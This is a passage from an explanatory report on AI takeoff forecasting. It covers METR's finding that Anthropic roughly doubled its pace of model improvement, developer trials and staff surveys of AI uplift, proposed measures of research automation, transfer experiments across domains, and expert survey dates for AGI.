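A limit on software improvement can also slow progress long before software reaches it. In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress then slows down even though most of the possible improvements remain. The true path of r could be more favourable, staying high until software is close to the limit, or much less favourable.

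### Ramez Naam's sceptical case

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that the feedback loop is far too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates from the best data available in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology.

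If Naam's measure of strength corresponds to r, the loop has an r of only 0.1 to 0.2. This is well below both Besiroglu and colleagues' range for image recognition and the lowest value that Davidson and Houlden consider. Removing both of Davidson and Houlden's upward adjustments and keeping all the downward ones still gives about 0.4. Halving this to 0.2 might be justified if growing computing power caused much of the progress that the historical estimates attribute to researchers. Nobody has ruled this out, but it is more pessimistic than the published estimates of r support.

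Naam also argues, correctly, that progress takes exponentially more resources and that ideas are getting harder to find, but the growth model already includes both effects. Even when r is 1.2, each doubling of software needs 1.78 times as much new research as the last. A human workforce can't keep growing that fast for long, whereas an automated one could grow even faster as its software improved. Naam's argument is therefore much stronger against continued progress by people alone than against an automated loop.

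Naam also argues that AI does much worse at real research than on benchmarks, citing the short task horizons measured at OpenAI and Google. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests had predicted. This is good evidence that full automation of research may take longer than those forecasts suggest. It is much weaker evidence about r, which concerns what happens once AI can do all the research.

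Naam's September article also found no sign of acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and Salvaggio reported that METR attributed about 80 percent of the increase to AI, which makes Naam's claim hard to maintain. But the doubling doesn't refute Naam's estimate of the feedback loop's strength, because AI can double the pace by making researchers more productive even if the resulting improvements do little to speed up the next round. A stronger test would be whether the pace keeps rising when a company's computing power and staff grow no faster than before.

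## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Researchers can already estimate how much AI helps people do AI research, although nobody can observe the full feedback loop until AI can do all of that research. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data in 2026. Other estimates come from trials with software developers and surveys of staff. The estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

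### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

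METR published its assessment on 5 November. Brinsa reports that most of the staff who worked on it thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

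| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The 95 percent interval allows for noise in the data but assumes that METR chose the right analysis. The other analyses therefore give a wider range, with hardly any acceleration at the low end.

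Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case the Anthropic-only figure of 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to trust the 1.9 figure.

METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks because most of its evidence comes from them. Most benchmark problems have clear goals and checkable answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is therefore unclear how far the finding applies to more complex work. Much of AI research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, has no answer that anyone can quickly check. So Anthropic's models could be gaining benchmark points twice as fast while their research taste improves more slowly.

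### A steeper trend or a single jump

A faster average pace over one year can come from a steeper trend, one unusually large step, or both. During that year, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of larger models, and larger models tend to score higher.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph to test this. The newer trend on the graph rises by 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 puts the older one at about 15. dprkay found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted the data quite well. The table shows three ways to gain 29 points in a year and what each would imply for the following year. The sizes of the jumps are illustrative.

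| Explanation | Points from the jump | Points from the trend | Expected gain the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper trend only | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Jump and steeper trend | 4.5 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Jump only | 14 | 15 | 15 |

Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue for the last row. Anthropic's unreleased models make that hard, because their scores kept rising quickly after the jump. But dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models are versions of public ones, since their dates match. If so, they add less independent evidence than the number of points on the graph suggests.

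The middle row would still be a large acceleration. In practice, a company has to pay for each new jump in model size, while a steeper trend may continue without that spending.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, was due to AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, 80 percent of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Lifland and colleagues derive the same figure from METR's estimates, and they changed their forecasts considerably because of it.

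METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration that began in late 2025. It thought other factors had probably mattered more at that time.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. METR could disclose whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material, but not the material itself.

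METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter. The public therefore has fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but has to rely on METR's word for why.

One rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that is still updated, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's finding by comparing Anthropic's ECI scores with OpenAI's. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the change at OpenAI, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year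 later.

This objection is serious because it explains the size of Anthropic's acceleration by something that had already happened elsewhere. It also fits METR's view that other factors helped start the acceleration. The two accounts differ mainly on what has kept the pace high since. Reasoning training could have raised the pace at first, and AI's help could have sustained it as the easiest gains from that training ran out.

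More data should help show whether scores are rising faster because of a new training method or because AI is doing more of the research. A new method used once should make the trend steeper once, after which scores should rise in a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's did. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of scores from one company is too little data to tell a straight line from a gently curving one.

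### Trials with software developers

A controlled trial can isolate AI's effect on people's work much better than a trend can. METR has run two such trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The tools have since improved so much that this result is mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026).

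| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taking 18 percent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both intervals in the second trial include zero effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial measured.

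METR's trial ran into trouble because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

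A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. With AI, eight take 18 hours each and two take 2 hours each, so the total falls from 200 hours to 148, a saving of 26 percent. If the developer leaves the last two tasks out of the trial, the total falls only from 160 hours to 144, and the trial would measure a saving of 10 percent.

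Measuring the time spent on each task had also become difficult. Developers who set an AI agent to work on one task often do something else while waiting, so it is unclear which task that time belongs to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable for these reasons. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, fixed lists of tasks, and assigning some developers to work entirely without AI instead of barring AI from particular tasks. This last option would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit those who depend on AI most.

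The second trial doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, because it studied outside developers using 2025 tools. Anthropic's researchers in October 2026 had much stronger models, including some unavailable outside the company.

### Asking staff how much AI helps them

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but respondents have to guess how long their work would have taken without it. METR's first trial showed that developers can be quite wrong about this.

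People can also mean different things by uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their work. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (how much useful work a person gets done). Suppose an engineer uses AI to build ten charts in a day, when each would have taken a day by hand. The engineer is working ten times as fast, but if the team needed only two of the charts, the day produced about as much value as two days without AI. Measuring speed can also understate the benefit of AI when it makes more valuable work possible.

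According to Cotra, Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 times from the company's internal models. Cotra roughly estimates that each researcher's work would have to be about 10 times as fast to match METR's estimate of overall progress. This is above Cotra's range for the initial doubling because it accounts for researchers having since used up the easier improvements.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to having ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. That is worth far more than having ten people on each job, because ten people have to coordinate and often slow one another down.

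It is encouraging that 10 and 12 are close, but this doesn't strongly confirm either number. Cotra calls the first number very uncertain, and it would be smaller if AI caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks. The second comes from people who may be reporting speed rather than value.

Researchers disagree about which AI company employees to survey about uplift. METR wants Anthropic to survey more of its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* instead recommends surveying the employees who best understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they aren't typical. They would reduce confusion about the question, but people who have thought a lot about AI forecasting may also have strong expectations about the answer. Redwood Research also suggests collecting data on what employees do with AI, then adjusting for low-value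 tasks they would have skipped without it.

### Why faster coding need not mean faster research

METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, measured in the second quarter of 2026, doesn't mean eight times as much research. But under several standard economic models, the increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. Kwa says that others at METR disagree.

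The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, or people may ask for software they would not have bothered to write themselves. If half of the new code added nothing, the real increase would be fourfold.

The effect also shrinks at each later stage. The next table starts from Anthropic's eightfold increase and assumes that each stage has two equally important inputs, that only one has grown faster than before, and that each can partly make up for the other.

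| Stage | Other input, unchanged | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code | | 8 times |
| Researchers' output | Everything researchers do besides coding | 2.8 times |
| Software progress | Experiment compute | 1.7 times |
| Overall AI progress | Growth in training compute | 1.3 times |

The first two reductions are square roots, as in Cotra's calculation, and the last is a simple average. An eightfold increase in code therefore speeds up AI progress by about a third. The result depends on the assumption of equal importance, but any similar calculation will show AI progress speeding up much less than code output.

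If METR's estimate of a doubling is right, extra code is unlikely to explain all of it. AI is probably also helping Anthropic's researchers with other work, such as analysing results, or improving the quality of their code. METR's estimate is also for October, several months after the period in which Anthropic counted the code, and Anthropic's models had improved in between.

### Measures that companies could report

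METR's assessment took eleven weeks and covered one company. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies regularly track a set of measures, because benchmarks mainly test software engineering and provide little information about how well AI chooses research ideas.

Here are five of their measures, with a reason why each could mislead on its own.

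| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | More time checking AI's work, less time doing the work | Checking may grow because AI makes more mistakes |
| Number of researchers | Research grows much faster than staff | More computing power could have the same effect |
| Capital's share of research spending | Spending on computing grows faster than spending on people | Larger training runs raise it too |
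| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | AI helps decide which major projects go ahead | Managers may ask for its advice and ignore it |
| What AI agents have permission to do | Agents can take more actions without approval | They may rarely use the permission |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together for this reason. If a company's research output rose while its staff stayed the same size and its researchers moved from writing code to checking it, the three facts together would be much stronger evidence of automation than any one alone.

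They also want companies to measure whether people still adequately control the research. For example, AI might be making more high-stakes decisions while mistakes in its work become more common. Another concern is that AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because it is harder to tell whether a system has become safer than whether it scores higher. Staff surveys could compare how much AI speeds up each kind.

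Anthropic gave METR several similar kinds of data, including staff numbers and how it used its training compute, but the public saw little of it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. That would make it harder for rivals to learn how a particular company had sped up its research, but it would also hide differences between companies, which could be large if only one or two had automated much of their work.

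### What the doubling implies about the feedback loop

Tom Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon be able to automate AI research fully, because it is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He sees only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power.

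Davidson reaches the second conclusion by dividing the loop into three stages. Better models, as measured by ECI, increase research labour. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. More effort produces better models.

His view of the first stage has changed most. He now thinks the link between ECI and labour is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate recent rise in ECI brought a large increase in quality-adjusted labour.

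Computing power could become a bottleneck in the second stage. On the strictest view, which Davidson has seen economists endorse, research can go no faster than its scarcest input allows. Labour at Anthropic has grown faster than before, but computing power has not, so on that view progress should hardly have sped up. A doubling of the pace of progress largely rules out that view, provided that AI's labour caused the doubling.

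Milder bottlenecks would be hard to detect at this stage. Suppose labour and experiments start out equally important and only labour increases. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

| Increase in research labour | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 0.67 | Research effort, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.8 times | No change |
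| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | No change |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times | No change |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 3.8 times | No change |

The first two columns of results are too close for METR's data to distinguish at an uplift of about 10, where Cotra thinks Anthropic may be, but they differ by a factor of more than eight at an uplift of 1,000. This is the bottleneck view that Davidson considers most plausible, in which a shortage of computing power starts to matter only later.

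METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Davidson adds that the doubling doesn't test whether discoveries would slow down if training runs stopped growing.

For the third stage, he points out that some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, as with the gains from reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. This suggests that each unit of effort produces slightly more improvement than he had thought. Anyone who agrees with nostalgebraist that AI's help explains little of Anthropic's acceleration should raise their estimate of this stage more, because easier progress must then explain more of the acceleration.

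But gains from reinforcement learning may not last. If companies are using up a large one-off opportunity, the third stage could look strong for a year or two and then weaken, just as AI takes over the research. Davidson is unsure whether acceleration will last, and is less confident that it will than Lifland and colleagues seem to be. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

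## Whether reaching one threshold leads to the other

If AI can soon do all of AI research, as Davidson now expects, it may or may not be able to do much else. AI research might require so many abilities that any system able to do it is already general. Otherwise, an AI that specializes in AI research might go on to build a general AI, or it might keep improving at work done on computers without ever matching people at other kinds of work.

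### What AI research requires

AI research has four main parts: writing code, running experiments, choosing which experiments to run, and coordinating with other researchers. The table gives a rough judgement of what each part requires besides technical skill.

| Part of the work | Broad knowledge | Long memory | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Little outside software | Needed for large projects | Useful, because every project has unwritten habits |
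| Running experiments | Little | Needed when runs last for weeks | Useful for spotting faults peculiar to one set-up |
| Research taste | Wide knowledge of the field and its neighbours | Needed to remember what failed and why | Probably essential, because large results are few and slow |
| Coordination | Knowledge of people and organisations | Needed to keep track of decisions | Probably essential, because colleagues and plans change |

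An AI could do most coding and run most experiments without being general. METR's time horizons mainly measure these two kinds of work, as a newcomer would do them, so a long horizon is weak evidence that an AI has research taste or can coordinate.

The case that research needs generality therefore rests on the judgement that research requires. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to train AI to do by trial and error. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argue that fully automating research would take AI that can operate ordinary software, coordinate with human teams and see complex projects through over long periods. Those abilities are useful in nearly every office job, so an AI that had them all could probably replace many other professionals too. Erdil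 and Barnett therefore expect most jobs to be automated before research is.

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks companies may find ways around these requirements. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, he names two especially plausible limitations of current AI: weak continual learning and low data efficiency, meaning that it learns little from a few examples. But he is not sure that automating AI research requires fixing either, and thinks that much larger versions of current systems, trained on far more varied and longer tasks, could plausibly automate all or nearly all of that research.

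AI systems that learn little from each case might compensate by pooling the experience of every copy in use. They could also work around their lack of continual learning by managing huge collections of files, while their developer regularly updated the model's weights and quickly built new training tasks.

These substitutes should work best where experience is plentiful. A company can run thousands of small experiments in the time one large training run takes. Its AIs could therefore pool a lot of experience with small experiments but very little with large runs, where a bad decision wastes the most computing power.

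### Drexler's specialised services

Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI research might not need a single capable researcher. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, he described research and development as a set of "relatively narrow technical tasks" that AI could take over one by one. One service might design a new system, another test it and a third upgrade it. Together, the services would improve AI technology, including themselves, without any one service rewriting itself.

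Drexler's example of a specialist is a translation system. Deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry would help it translate, but it would still only translate. An AI can therefore have broad knowledge and a narrow task. For the same reason, Drexler argues that a general ability to develop AI doesn't imply general ability in any particular system.

Companies have since mostly used copies of one broadly trained model for coding, translation and many other tasks, rather than separate specialists. That counts against Drexler's account of how companies would organise AI, but not against the claim that specialists would be enough. A harder problem is that some service still has to choose what to investigate. Drexler expects basic research to need relatively little human guidance, but METR's judgement tasks suggest that it still needed a good deal in late 2026.

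The services would also broaden as a group, because one of them would develop new services on request. Drexler treats "comprehensive" in this model as equivalent to "general" in AGI. Davidson's definition of AGI allows for many narrow AIs working together, so by that definition the collection would eventually pass the general threshold even if no single service did.

### What automated researchers could and could not supply

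Kokotajlo expects new kinds of AI, including ones that learn continually or from much less data, to start arriving soon after automation makes AI research dramatically faster. Automated researchers could also write better training algorithms and build huge numbers of practice environments. All of this work happens on computers, and if general ability needs nothing else, a system that passes the research threshold should fairly quickly produce one that passes the general threshold. But the AI Futures Project calls the step in its model from research ability to general ability "very rough".

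In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how much AI has to learn from the outside world. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that AI will often have to learn unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still makes mistakes. Narayanan thinks the harm from errors explains why AI tools that write research reports were more useful than ones that did people's shopping, since a bad paragraph is easier to undo than a bad purchase.

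Ajeya Cotra argues that skills might transfer from fields where AIs can practice easily. In Cotra's example, 10 million practice runs on video games might mean that an AI needs only 10,000 long real-world examples to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. At 100 examples a day, a company could collect 10,000 in 100 days, but 10 million would take about 274 years. The amount of transfer could therefore determine whether general ability arrives within months of automated research or has to wait for another way of learning.

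Slow feedback is a separate obstacle. Copies of an AI can work on thousands of cases at once, but each case still takes just as long. If a skill takes ten rounds of six-month projects to learn, and each round depends on the results of the last, learning it takes five years. Good simulations could shorten this, and Narayanan agrees that truly convincing ones would count strongly against a speed limit.

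Permission matters in a similar way. A hospital that refuses to let an AI treat patients limits the AI's impact. If the AI can learn to treat patients only by treating them, the refusal also limits its capability.

Narayanan also asked why AI's abilities should become less uneven, since reasoning models seemed to be making them more so. Cotra replied that they might even out all at once, because the large AI companies see a truly general system as the grand prize. Cotra had argued earlier that some skills, such as coding, were already superhuman, while two more basic ones were below human level: noticing and correcting one's own errors, and learning without masses of data. If companies brought those two up to human level, AI might become reliable in many fields at once. This is a version of the missing-piece argument in which automated researchers look for the missing piece.

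The two agreed on much of what would count as evidence. Narayanan would be most convinced if developers produced, purely or mostly in a laboratory, a real-world skill such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Strong evidence could also come from inside AI companies, if AIs there were rapidly gaining authority over purchasing, large sums of money and the work of whole teams. METR's investigation of Anthropic was the kind of inspection they had in mind, but its public findings mainly cover the speed of research, and outsiders can learn little from them about how widely Anthropic's staff defer to AI.

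### How evenly AI has improved

If progress in one field spread easily to others, a speed-up in maths and coding should also appear elsewhere. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated with reasoning models, using three measures that draw mainly on those two fields. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier results on each measure and compared how well they predicted scores over the following six months. On all three measures, a pair of straight lines predicted scores best, with one line for reasoning models and a lower, flatter one for other models.

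A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, so the analysis found no acceleration there. WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems are closer to AI research than school maths is, which suggests that the gains did not fully carry over even to a neighbouring field. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. The analysis could also have missed a real acceleration, because only about a year of WeirdML data came from before reasoning models.

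METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared more fields, using nine existing benchmarks rather than new tests. It estimated how long people need for the tasks and calculated the time horizon that would produce each model's published score. For self-driving, it used the time Tesla's cars run between failures.

| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
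| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |

A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was a little under two years behind software, and it would stay that far behind if both kept the same pace. A field that was also 50-fold behind but improved at self-driving's pace would need more than nine years to reach the level software had already reached.

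These are noisy estimates, and some of the gap may have had a simple cause. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 percent of the failures its creators examined. The sample of fields also makes AI look more capable than it is, because benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, use skills that these benchmarks hardly cover.

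METR found no field in which growth was clearly slowing. This fits the expectation that one threshold will follow the other, but it is not evidence of transfer, because developers could have produced the same pattern by training models in each field separately. If a general threshold requires every ability, the pace in the slowest fields matters most. That pace also matters for automating AI research, because METR expects the date of full automation to depend on the last skills that AI acquires.

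### Experiments on transfer

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a model in one field and measuring its performance in others. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a large open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) trained two small models only on geometry, rewarding correct intermediate steps. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on maths, science, logic or puzzles and tested it on all four.

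| Training | Test | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | Six other coding benchmarks | Up 4.7 to 20 points |
| Geometry | AMC, a general maths contest | Up 12.1 points (larger model), 6 (smaller) |
| Geometry | LiveBench-Reasoning, a general reasoning test | Up 3.5 points (larger model), 7 (smaller) |
| Any of the four fields | MATH500, a set of maths problems | Up about 20 points |
| Fields other than logic | Logic | Little change |
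| Fields other than puzzles | Puzzles | Little change |

The coding result is the most relevant to automated research. One of the six benchmarks involves building software over several hours, longer than any task in the training. The model completed five of the benchmark's 20 projects after training, up from one. Some ability to sustain long tasks therefore carried over from shorter ones. But 20 projects is a small sample, and all six benchmarks test only coding.

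The maths results are less impressive than they look. If training on puzzles improves maths nearly as much as training on maths does, the model had probably already learned the maths from earlier training on text, and almost any practice at reasoning helped it use that knowledge. Such gains are possible only in fields that the earlier training covered heavily.

Transfer can also be negative. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), maths training improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. Coding practice improved performance on most other tasks for a model already trained to follow instructions, but reduced it for the version without that training. Part of the decline was superficial, because that version had picked up a rigid format that prevented the graders from finding its answers.

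General ability depends most on whether training on checkable tasks improves work that no program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that transfer mostly goes from open-ended tasks to checkable ones. Models that practised on ordinary chat requests, scored by a second model that judges the quality of answers, improved at maths and coding nearly as much as models trained on maths. When a program checked the answers instead, models improved much less at open-ended work. Those gains levelled off whatever the models practised on, and further improvement required scoring by the second model.

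This result is evidence against the idea that a company can train a model on maths and code and get good judgement without training for it directly. It also suggests that better judges could help, and automated researchers might build them. But a judge has to learn what good work looks like, and in law or management it may again have to learn this from people's opinions and real results. The experiment used small models that answered in one turn without extended reasoning, so larger systems might behave differently.

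Other evidence is mixed. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on maths preserved a model's other abilities better than training it to imitate worked solutions, but brought only limited gains outside maths. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) is more optimistic, citing DeepSeek-R1, which writes fiction very well even though most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning. The rest of its training may also have helped.

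*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) suggests why results differ so much. Models trained on artificial tasks carried over a preference for examining a problem's structure before starting, but they needed practice in a particular field to carry out the steps reliably. If that holds for larger systems, an automated AI researcher might quickly see how to approach a legal dispute and still handle it worse than an ordinary lawyer. None of these experiments measured how much less practice a system needs in a new field after training elsewhere, which is the quantity in Cotra's example.

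### Four possible orders

| Order | What would have to be true | Takeoff it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow first | AI research can do without human-like learning on the job, and its results soon supply the missing abilities | Fast, and mostly inside AI companies until late |
| General first | Research judgement is harder to automate than most professional work | Gradual and highly visible |
| Together | Research and other expert work are waiting for the same ability | Short, starting from both thresholds at about the same time |
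| Narrow without general | Other fields need data, time or permission that automated research can't supply | Rapid in software and maths, with a long wait for the rest |

"General first" is possible only if the general bar is set at about the level of an ordinary professional, not a top expert.

In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes what the first two orders might look like to outside observers. Cotra measures takeoff by how far fields such as batteries and robotics advance in each calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. In a fast takeoff, AI improves itself for months while physical technology hardly changes, and the resulting AI then produces centuries' worth of technology in months or less. In a slow takeoff, AI needs robots and factories as well as software to improve itself, so people see physical changes before AI can fully replace scientists,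 though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

In Erdil and Barnett's version of "general first", progress is even slower at the start, because AI would improve mainly through companies adding computing power. They supported this by observing that decades of better programming tools had sped up research only marginally. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, is evidence against that part of their argument, though not against the order they predict.

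If the thresholds arrive together, reaching one may give little warning of the other. AI would keep helping researchers and other professionals without replacing them, until something like reliable learning on the job made it possible to replace both. The common factor in benchmark scores and companies' use of one model for many jobs fit this scenario fairly well, though the wide differences between fields fit it less well.

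"Narrow first" and "narrow without general" would look the same until AI had automated its own research, and perhaps for some time afterwards. Which of them happened would depend largely on how well AI's skills transferred to other professions. "Narrow first" would be likely if AI needed 100 days of real-world examples to learn each profession, but if it needed centuries' worth, "narrow without general" would be likely unless researchers found a more efficient way for it to learn. In that case, measuring takeoff until AI is superhuman at everything would give a slow takeoff, however good AI had become at software.

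## How forecasters turn thresholds into dates and takeoff estimates

Some forecasters ask experts when AI will reach a threshold. Others build models that calculate a date from trends. With both methods, the date depends heavily on which threshold the forecaster chooses, and sometimes on small details in its wording.

### Asking people for dates

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. They turned each person's answers into a probability curve and averaged the curves for each question. The average reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

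These dates are hard to reconcile because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap of nearly 70 years but suggest several possibilities. Only the task question included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They may also have thought about physical work only when they considered occupations, or about whether employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions for both questions were to ignore adoption.

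The answers also depended on the format of the question. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would be 10, 50 or 90 percent likely, while the other half gave the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 or 50 years. For the task question, a 50 percent chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. By comparison, the combined date moved 13 years earlier between the previous survey and this one, a year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

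AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations. In that analysis, the median expert thinks full automation is 20 percent likely by 2048 and 80 percent likely by 2103. Pooling avoids choosing between the two wordings, but hides how much the answers to them differ.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Under the panel's definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters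 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 40 percent. The experts gave 2065 as the 75 percent date under the same assumption, so rough interpolation puts the unconditional 50 percent date in the late 2050s.

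The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. A commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for correcting a confusion in the panel's first report between forecasts of what panelists would say and forecasts of what would happen.

| Who and when | Threshold | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
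| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, December 2025 | AGI | 2030 |

The panel's threshold is lower than the 2023 survey's task threshold because it leaves out physical work and lets AI cost more than people. The panel also answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. Yet its dates are no earlier than the survey's, so the difference must come from who answered and how the institute asked the question.

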